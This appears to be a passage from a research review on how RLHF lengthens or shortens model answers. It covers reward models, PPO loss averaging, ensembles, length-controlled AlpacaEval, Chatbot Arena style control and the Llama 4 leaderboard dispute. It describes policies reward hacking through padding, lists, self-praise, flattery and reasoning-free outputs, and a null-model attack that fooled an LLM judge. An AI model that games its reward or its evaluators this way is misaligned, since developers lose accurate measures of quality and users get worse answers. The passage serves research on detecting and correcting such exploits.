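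Twenty-five people who work with language models also judged the answers. They preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, and the concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. Hu and colleagues then replaced the ordinary answers with references from the same 200-word band as the answer being tested. People now preferred the detailed answers 56.0% of the time and the concise ones 29.6% of the time. Matching the length moved both figures about halfway to 50%, so differences in length, along with whatever information came with them, probably account for about half of these people's preferences.

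Extra length eventually stopped helping. GPT-4 wrote answers in five length bands and judged each set against its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 63% at 541 words and 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913. Entropy was still rising at 913 words, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency.

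That explanation exposes a weakness in the theory. Hu and colleagues measure desirability only by the win rate, so they can attribute to desirability anything that entropy fails to predict. Entropy is also a crude measure of useful information, since an irrelevant fact raises it as much as a relevant one. Nobody seems to have repeated the split with better measures of desirability or information.

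Firmer evidence that length carries information comes from counting what shorter answers leave out. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers told models that a user prefers short answers, then checked which items relevant to the user's decision the answers still included. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96% to 89%. Most of the loss came from the shortening itself, so a developer who treats every extra word as padding will overlook it. But DeepSeek removed 71% of its words and lost only seven percentage points of the critical items, so most of the words it cut were less important. Both models were more likely to drop optional items than critical ones.

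Preference training can make answers both longer and better. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. For the largest model, DPO lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words and raised the win rate against GPT-4 by 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was 7.0 points. The smaller models kept 68% and 79% of their gains in the same comparison. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, but length seems to explain much less of the improvement in these runs than in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run, where almost none of the reward gain remained between answers of similar length.

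### Growth that comes from the loss

Answers can lengthen even when the reward does not depend on length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) identify the way PPO averages its loss over tokens as one cause.

PPO typically receives a single reward at the end of an answer. It compares this reward with what its value network predicted, and the difference, R, is the news that training has to act on. PPO passes R back to earlier tokens, shrinking it at each step by a factor λ, which developers often set to 0.95. Added up over a long answer, these credits come to about R/(1 − λ), or 20 times R, however many tokens the answer contains. PPO then divides by the number of tokens, T. Leaving aside errors in the value network's other predictions, the average loss is therefore proportional to

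−R / (T(1 − λ))

If an answer does worse than predicted and R is −0.5, the formula gives a loss of 0.10 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000, because it spreads the penalty over more tokens. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the longer of two equally bad answers. If the answer is good and R is 1, the loss is −0.20 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000, so training favours the shorter answer. Averaging therefore promotes length only when answers mostly earn negative rewards.

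Fatemi and colleagues tested this on four olympiad maths problems that a small reasoning model never solved. Every attempt earned −0.5, so the reward did not favor long attempts over short ones. Answers still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. On problems the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy rose. They call the growth "fundamentally different from reward hacking" because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward. They find a related effect in GRPO, where a below-average answer makes the policy less likely to stop at the point where that answer ended.

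It's unclear how much this matters when the reward comes from a learned preference model, which Fatemi and colleagues did not test. Under Bradley-Terry, the sign of any single score is arbitrary. Subtracting five points from every score would not change any of the reward model's comparisons, but by this analysis it could make answers longer until the value network learned to expect the lower scores. GRPO subtracts each group's average, which produces both negative and positive values, and their effects on length may partly cancel.

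In practice, the reward model probably affects answer length more than loss averaging does. Bu and colleagues put their four reward models on a common scale and ran PPO against each with the same settings. The policies' average answers ranged from 125 to 261 tokens, a wider spread than loss averaging alone would produce. Because loss averaging can still contribute to growth, a developer who sees it should check the sign and scale of the rewards before blaming the reward model.

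### A run with mixed results

Kutalev and Markoff's PPO run gives limited support to the view that longer answers are harmless or useful. Length and reward rose together only early in training, after which reward kept growing through other changes in the answers. In the final side-by-side comparison, the trained model did better than its SFT model on several types of task and worse on others. Kutalev and Markoff don't identify the judges or report any control for length, so a preference for longer answers could account for some of the wins.

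They do report that, on pairs of summaries from the SFT model, their reward model agreed with human assessors 72% of the time when the assessors preferred the longer summary and 34% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. On seven of the ten types of task, it agreed with them less than half the time when they preferred the shorter answer. Assessors often did prefer longer answers, but the reward model often preferred them even when the assessors did not.

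### Where reward models overshoot

This overshoot is the most serious problem for the view that longer answers are harmless or useful. Even if people prefer longer answers, a reward model may favor length considerably more than they do, and the policy is trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to measure the gap between reward models' and people's preferences for length with content held fixed. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one, making it longer while changing "nothing" else. GPT-4o then shortened the long version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average, whereas the majority of human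 judges preferred it in only 33.7% of pairs. The human figure is based on the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and split votes. Its standard error is about five points, which is small enough to show that people tended to prefer the shorter answer.

The content may not have stayed the same, however. In the sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, all in much stiffer prose. Judges may have disliked the prose more than the length. Defenders of context-dependent length would also expect people to want short answers to one-sentence questions, so the result might not carry over to requests for advice or analysis.

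Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on examples in which a padded answer is rejected. The models' preference for longer answers fell by 15 points, but their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. The models favored length less overall but were not detectably better at identifying when people preferred a longer answer. Bu and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier corrections.

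A similar gap appears in speech. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested audio models as judges on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every model tended to pick the longer answer. The bias had little effect on system rankings because ties made up only about a fifth of the data. It could do more harm in training, where many of a policy's answers to the same prompt will be close in quality.

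The gap between model and human judgments narrows when longer answers also contain more. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the detailed answers a win rate of 65.8%, compared with 61.6% from people. People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, giving them a win rate of 10.8%, compared with 16.0% from GPT-4. People also gave concise answers from two other models a lower win rate than GPT-4 did. These results are consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' if people mainly want the content of longer answers, while models also score answers somewhat higher for length that adds little.

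Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that asked people to choose between short and long answers while trying to keep the content equal. Other recent user studies let the content vary, and their results are mixed. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a group of 11 participants tended to scan long answers for the relevant parts rather than read them through, but when researchers asked, they tended to say they valued the length. In *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people asked Google's Gemini health questions, and some of them could make its answers shorter or longer. Having this option increased their sense of control, which was associated with greater satisfaction.

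What people say they like may also differ from what helps them. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after each reply from an AI tutor. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds, even after the researchers accounted for length. The researchers did not experimentally vary length, and students who were already struggling may have received longer replies, so the extra words may not have reduced understanding.

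## The case that length is one symptom among several

The first two views differ on what longer answers mean. On a third view, that question matters less than it seems, because a policy exploits whatever its reward model overvalues, and length is only the most common such feature, as Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe it. A developer may therefore learn something from a rising length curve but very little from a flat one, since the policy could be exploiting another feature.

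A little algebra supports this, starting again from the idealised optimum that weights each answer by exp(R/λ). Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, much as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a general statistic to track unwanted behaviour. While the policy has moved only a little, the average of g changes by about

Cov(g, R) / λ

where Cov(g, R) is the covariance between the feature and the reward among the SFT model's answers to the same prompt. If g is the number of tokens, the formula describes length growth, but it applies just as well to compliments, bullet points or apologies. Length stays flat whenever its own covariance with reward is zero, whatever the covariances of other features.

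The formula may also explain why length growth is so common. Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so training can favour the longer ones from the first step. If an SFT model compliments the user in only one of every thousand answers, the presence of a compliment hardly varies between answers, so its covariance with reward is tiny even if the reward model scores compliments very highly.

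### Lists, copying and missing numbers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of reward model ensembles. It asked whether several reward models used together are harder for a policy to exploit than a single one. If the models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel many of them.

The researchers pretrained T5, a small language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed so that the models would differ. They fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble combined five of these, either from five different pretraining runs or all from the same one. They then trained policies with PPO against both single reward models and ensembles.

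In two of the three tasks, the reward models were trained on preference comparisons. These were TL;DR, where the policy summarised Reddit posts, and Helpfulness, where it wrote an assistant's next reply in a conversation. In the third, XSum, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward model scored whether the article supported the summary. That reward model was trained on examples labelled for logical entailment, not on preferences.

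The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet they often disagreed about which answer was best. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two mid-sized models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 39% of the time. These disagreements made ensembles useful. A larger outside reward model scored the policies trained on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models. Loosening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the score from 1.43 to −0.35 for a policy trained against a single reward model, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 for one trained against an ensemble from different pretraining runs.

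Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the ensembles had missed. They picked five ways the trained policies' outputs differed sharply from the SFT model's and from the training data, and plotted a simple statistic for each against training steps. For the two preference tasks, they also showed each statistic's value in preferred and rejected answers.

On Helpfulness, the policy produced more lists as training went on. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. By the end of training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

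A rough calculation shows how small a bias could do this. Suppose the SFT model also wrote lists 8% of the time. At the idealised optimum, lists reach 50% of answers if their reward is 2.4λ higher than that of other answers. In this run λ was 0.05, so the lead would be 0.12 points, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater prefers the list under the Bradley-Terry model. Lists would then make up 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones. Both figures round to 8%, so a developer could study the preference data carefully and still not predict the increase in lists.

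On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest run of text that a summary shared with the original post also doubled. A length curve would have revealed the problem in this run, and copying adds little as a separate warning because a summary twice as long might share twice as much text without any change in how it was written.

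On XSum, summaries quickly became shorter rather than longer and contained fewer numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members. A short, vague summary makes fewer claims that the article might not support. Ensembles helped relatively little on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

The five reward models shared these errors because they all learned from the same data and can all extend the same trend to answers far outside it. Combining their scores helps when only one model scores a bad answer too highly, as happened with one published off-topic reply. Ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but to be overconfident far from their training data. The policy moves towards those distant answers, so disagreement among the reward models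 would be a poor warning of exploits like these.

The list result is the most relevant to monitoring, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't report length for the Helpfulness run, so a length alarm might have gone off there too. They also don't measure whether the lists themselves made replies worse.

### Rewards that shorten answers

Models have gained reward by writing less on at least one task besides XSum. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), models at Meta read a piece of content and a moderation policy, explained their reasoning and gave a true-or-false verdict. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty, and the basic reward depended on whether the verdict was correct. Explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some had almost no content besides the verdict.

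The measured rate of factual errors fell as the explanations got shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the shortening, since an explanation that makes fewer claims gives a checker less to fault. In this case the exploit improved both the reward and an outside measure of quality, so a developer relying on either would have been reassured.

Making the explanations longer again did not reliably fix the problem. A bonus for staying within a target length raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.54 on one model and left it at 0.49 on another. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning brought the two models to 0.60 and 0.61. The margins of error are wide throughout, but on the second model the larger gain came from rewarding the content of the explanation.

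In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to read two research ideas and predict which would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and following the required format could earn 1 more. In a run that used a variant of GRPO, response length shot up near step 24,000 and reward dropped sharply. The output then collapsed to nine tokens, which was enough for the format and the prediction but included no reasoning, and reward recovered to about its earlier level.

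An alarm for length growth would have gone off while the run was unstable and losing reward, then stopped as the model learned the exploit. When Mule and colleagues penalised answers under 600 characters, the model's answers became long again, but it repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction instead of reasoning.

Both studies based the reward on correct labels, not learned preferences. A bare label can earn full reward under that scheme, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices will often score such an answer poorly. It is also debatable how much was lost, since Mule and colleagues' run without worked examples of reasoning reached 72.7% accuracy, against 71.4% for a version that started from such examples and kept producing explanations. Someone who wanted only predictions might call the nine-token answers efficient.

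*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a similar decline in models that handle images and text. Accuracy reward rose as answers steadily shortened, which the paper calls reward hacking because the short answers were often incomplete. It is unclear how often reward hacking shortens answers in ordinary preference training.

### Planted features, confidence and flattery

Rewarding features other than length can also do real damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately building a flaw into the reward. A language model scored answers against a list of criteria, and the researchers added 0.5 to the score if an answer had one chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The bonus didn't depend on the answer's length.

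Six of the eight policies began to exploit the bonus, between steps 68 and 478. After that, the rewarded score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The researchers suspect that the other two policies never found the bonus because the feature was too rare in their answers, which fits the covariance argument. Among the policies trained on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. A planted bonus is cruder than a bias that a reward model picks up from raters, so the timing may not carry over.

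The closest measurement with a learned preference reward comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. As the penalty rose from zero to its largest value, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tracked only that and length would have thought the run was healthy.

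Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that reward models can treat a lack of hedging as confidence. Length fell in this experiment, but only because of the penalty. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show a policy exploiting something else while length stays flat in ordinary training, and no recent study that measured length seems to have documented such a case. Rafailov and colleagues did find that DPO can overoptimise even with a length penalty.

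Flattery has no consistent relation to length. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a weak positive correlation overall (0.18) between length and sycophancy. The correlation was 0.55 when the user claimed authority, but −0.16 when the user wanted their ego flattered. In those ego-driven cases, the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Both studies compare answers from finished models, so they can't show how length changes as a model learns to flatter.

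Sycophancy may not always come from the reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of human preference, so a reward model trained on those preferences could overvalue agreement. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in open models and found that most of the increase came before preference training, the last stage. Preference training added nothing for SmolLM3 and 7.2 percentage points for Tülu 3. A developer therefore can't assume that a sycophantic model learned the habit by exploiting a reward model.

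The features a policy exploits probably also depend on the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026) tested two reward models and found that one penalised confident wording and heavy formatting while the other rewarded both. Neither favoured longer answers. The test used only two or three pairs of answers per feature, so the result is an illustration at best, but it is a reason to test the particular reward model in use.

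### Watching more than length

A monitor built on this view would give a sharp fall in length the same weight as a sharp rise, and would track other features too. Eisenstein and colleagues' plots are a reasonable template. At each checkpoint, a developer could record the average length, the share of answers with lists, the amount of copied text and the frequency of numbers or confident phrases. The developer could then compare each statistic with its value in the preferred and rejected answers, which requires no judge. A rise in the share of answers with lists from 8% to 50% would be easy to see.

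The covariance formula suggests a check that developers can run before training. They can score several of the SFT model's answers to each prompt and see which features go with higher reward. Subtle biases take a fair amount of data to find. If rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of one point, detecting that lists score 0.12 points higher takes roughly 4,000 scored answers. Developers would also need to repeat the check during training, because features that were rare in the SFT model's answers can become common as the policy changes.

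Tracking more features produces more false alarms. If a developer tracks 20 independent statistics and each one raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs, 64% of healthy runs will set off at least one. Some changes in these statistics will also be improvements, since lists suit some questions. Eisenstein and colleagues chose their five statistics after seeing what the policies had done, but a developer has to choose in advance and may leave out the one that would reveal reward hacking. Some researchers avoid this choice by looking for signs of exploitation in a model's internal representations.

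## Do the gains survive when length is held equal?

During training, developers usually measure quality by asking another language model to compare answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. If that judge also favours longer answers, padding will raise the win rate along with the reward, and a hacked model will look better even if its answers have got worse. Useful content would also raise the win rate, so a rise can't settle the dispute over what length growth means.

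Comparing answers of equal length should help show whether the gains survive. Singhal and colleagues did this for a reward model's scores by grouping answers into length buckets. Researchers have mostly used regression to account for length in judges' verdicts.

### A regression that removes length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known correction for length. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for length because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models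 could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(evaluated model wins on instruction x) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability, with z = 0 giving 50%. The model term θ measures how much better or worse the evaluated model is than the baseline overall. In the length term, Δ is the evaluated answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, s is the standard deviation of that difference across the instructions, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length. In the instruction term, γₓ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects the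 comparison.

The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1. It is nearly linear around zero and flattens beyond about two, so the first extra paragraph affects the prediction much more than the fifth. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γₓ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result can still be interpreted as a win rate, because a model compared with itself gets 50% and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

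In an invented example without the instruction term, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1.0, and the evaluated model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the sum is 0.36 and the predicted raw win rate is about 59%. With the length term set to zero, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is about 40%, so the model looks better than the baseline only because it writes more.

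With the same numbers, a rising raw win rate can hide a decline in quality. Suppose that earlier in training this model's answers were as long as the baseline's, so its raw and controlled win rates were both 40%. Training then makes the answers one standard deviation longer and also worse, and the model term drops to −0.8. The raw win rate rises to 49%, while the controlled one falls to 31%. A developer who had only the raw figure would think the run was going well.

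### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues first checked how easily someone could change the score by asking for longer or shorter answers. They gave several models the AlpacaEval instructions unchanged, with a request to be as concise as possible, and with a request for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
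|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, one sentence in the prompt moved the raw win rate by 41 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 10. Mixtral's length-controlled score barely changed. But the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 still moved by 12 points each after the correction, down from 14 and 15. Dubois and colleagues report that the typical spread fell from 25% of a model's average score to 10%. Part of that drop comes from higher average scores, because the correction raises the scores of models that write less than the baseline.

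Even a perfect length correction should lower the score of an answer that left out something important. Models told to be concise do leave things out, and *Remembered as Brief* found that some of these omissions mattered to the user in two other models. We can't tell from the table how much of the remaining 12 points reflects lost content and how much reflects length bias that the regression missed.

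The second test was whether length control made AlpacaEval agree more closely with people. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who see two anonymous answers to their own prompt, and which they treat as an imperfect standard. Over 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

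If the improvement is real, it also suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favours longer answers more than Arena's voters do. The voters tend to favour longer answers too, so if GPT-4 Turbo's preference were only as strong as theirs, removing the effect of length from its verdicts should have made the two rankings agree less. Instead, they agreed more. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models also overvalue length relative to human preferences.

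When length is held equal, the largest rank losses fall on open models that had gone through RLHF, according to Dubois and colleagues. One of these, a version of Mistral trained with DPO and a reward model called PairRM, gave answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places. Some of the rank changes reflect only small changes in win rate. Guanaco-13B, near the bottom of the leaderboard, lost 12 places when its win rate went from 3.5% to 3.0%.

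Dubois and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. That reading is reasonable, but it concerns finished models that differ in many ways besides their preference training. The DPO model kept 30 of its 35 points with length controlled, but without the controlled score of the model it started from, we can't tell how much of the gain from training survived.

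*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combines several improvements to DPO. It reports length-controlled win rates because the extra length that DPO produces can inflate uncontrolled ones. The method raised the controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. A leftover length effect of the size seen in the prompting test is far too small to explain a gain of nearly 29 points. In Hu and colleagues' TÜLU 2 comparison, most of the gain from DPO also survived at similar lengths.

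Zhao and colleagues' result is somewhat weaker evidence because they also used AlpacaEval to choose between versions of the method. When researchers try many settings and keep the one with the highest length-controlled win rate, they are optimising for that win rate, which will also reflect whatever else the judge happens to like. Still, preference training clearly can produce large gains that aren't just length, although this doesn't show that any particular run did.

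### When the extra length was earned

Length control assumes that a model affects the judge's verdict both directly, through what it writes, and indirectly, through how long its answers are. Statisticians call length a mediator because it lies on the causal path from the model to the verdict. Dubois and colleagues aim to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of swapping one model for another while holding length fixed.

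That works if length affects the verdict only as a bias. But the regression doesn't measure content, so, like the length buckets, it attributes to length anything good that tends to come with longer responses.

Correcting for length can remove real improvements. Suppose a judge has no length bias. On half of the instructions, the policy adds a useful worked step that makes its answer longer than the baseline's, and it wins 70% of those comparisons. On the other half, it adds nothing, its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 45%. The raw win rate is 57.5%. Leaving aside the instruction term and regularisation, the regression can fit both groups exactly by giving length a large positive coefficient. It then predicts a win rate of 45% at equal length. The correction has removed the entire contribution of the worked steps, so the policy appears worse than the baseline even though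 it is better.

A judge who liked long answers and didn't care about worked steps could have given exactly the same verdicts. No regression on lengths and verdicts can tell these two judges apart. That requires an experiment that changes the length while keeping the content, or changes the content while keeping the length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. That may be the wrong comparison for a developer who wants to know whether people are better off with the new model.

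The correction can also err in the opposite direction and overrate a model. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless model had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because it lost when its answers were short and won when they were of normal length, the regression without a safeguard put its controlled win rate at 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This cut the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

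A simpler correction did worse. It averages the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate where it wrote less. With this correction, the cut-off answers gained 40.8 points. Even without deliberate cheating, a policy that learned to give very short, bad answers to hard questions would get some of the same undeserved credit.

The formula can also fail when the model's answers are much longer than the baseline's. It estimates φ from differences between instructions, so it needs some instructions on which the model's lead in length is small. If a late checkpoint's answers were at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's on every instruction, tanh(Δ/s) would always be between 0.995 and 1. The length term would be nearly constant, so the data couldn't separate it from the model term, and the penalty on φ would shift most of the length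 effect to the model term. The controlled win rate would then end up close to the raw one just when length mattered most. Lengths usually vary too much between instructions for such an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible in a run where every answer grows. Similarly, the length buckets failed on WebGPT because few answers from the two models were of comparable length.

### Length is not the whole of style

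Even a perfect length correction would not account for other superficial features. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with concrete measures of alignment. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and model judges deliberately flawed answers and found the ratings too lenient towards factual errors. A policy could exploit either weakness without making its responses longer.

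The most extreme result comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which built "null models" that return the same text whatever the question. One of them reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, while the best genuine model with a verified score had 57.5%. A human rater would not have preferred the null model's output, which answered nothing. Length control raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% because its output was short.

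This was a deliberate attack on the judge, and an ordinary training run is unlikely to produce anything like it, because a policy trained against a separate reward model isn't trained on the judge's verdicts. The risk grows if developers use the same judge for training and evaluation, or repeatedly select checkpoints by its scores. The null-model results still show that a high length-controlled win rate doesn't prove the answers are good, so someone has to read them.

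### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. In the summer of 2024, many people were surprised that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in the published comparisons, GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused rather too many requests.

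Chatbot Arena, too, calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, adds four style features to that calculation: answer length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as

(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

which LMSYS then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval's correction, which gives every model its own length coefficient, this one estimates a single coefficient per feature from all the votes.

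Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for length, or for the content that longer answers carry.

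The effect on individual models was less one-sided. This is how a few of them ranked overall with each kind of control:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini lost two places when LMSYS controlled for length and five when it controlled for formatting. Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length correction and eight from the formatting correction. The top-ranked model stayed first throughout. Length explained more than any other feature on average, but a developer who corrected only for length would have missed the larger changes in these two models' ranks.

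LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, so something unmeasured may make answers both longer and better. Its example is a step-by-step explanation in answer to a reasoning question. Refusals cause a related problem because they are usually short and usually lose. The regression has no term for refusing, so those losses help make short answers look unpopular.

LMArena has also had to control for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, because newer models had become more emotionally expressive. LMArena repeats the warning that a positive tone might go with better answers for reasons that the data don't capture. Developers who optimise for votes will tend to find features that the current correction leaves out, and the site can control for a feature only after someone has noticed it.

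### The Llama 4 dispute

This happened publicly in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, appeared second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first assumed the entry was the downloadable model, then added a correction because Meta's announcement had credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

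LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. It adds that Meta had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

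According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth place with style control switched on. LMArena then ranked the version that Meta had released. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post on X that reported it in 32nd place, below several older models.

The episode shows that a model tuned to please voters could keep most of its rank after a correction for length and formatting. The correction lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version, which lacked that tuning, ranked another 27 places lower with the same voters. Style control may therefore have removed only a small part of the customisation's effect, and features such as warmth and emojis, which it didn't cover at the time, could account for some of the remaining gap. But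 the two versions may also have differed in substance, and Meta didn't publish what it had changed. Ranks are also a poor measure of distance where many models have similar scores.

### How evaluations treat length in 2026

The leading human-preference evaluations still correct for length, along with other features. Arena still publishes a style-controlled table for text. A staff member updated the public copy after a user, andreferretti, reported in 2026 that a recent Gemini model was missing (*Text style control is out of sync*). Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its September 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, controls for response length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

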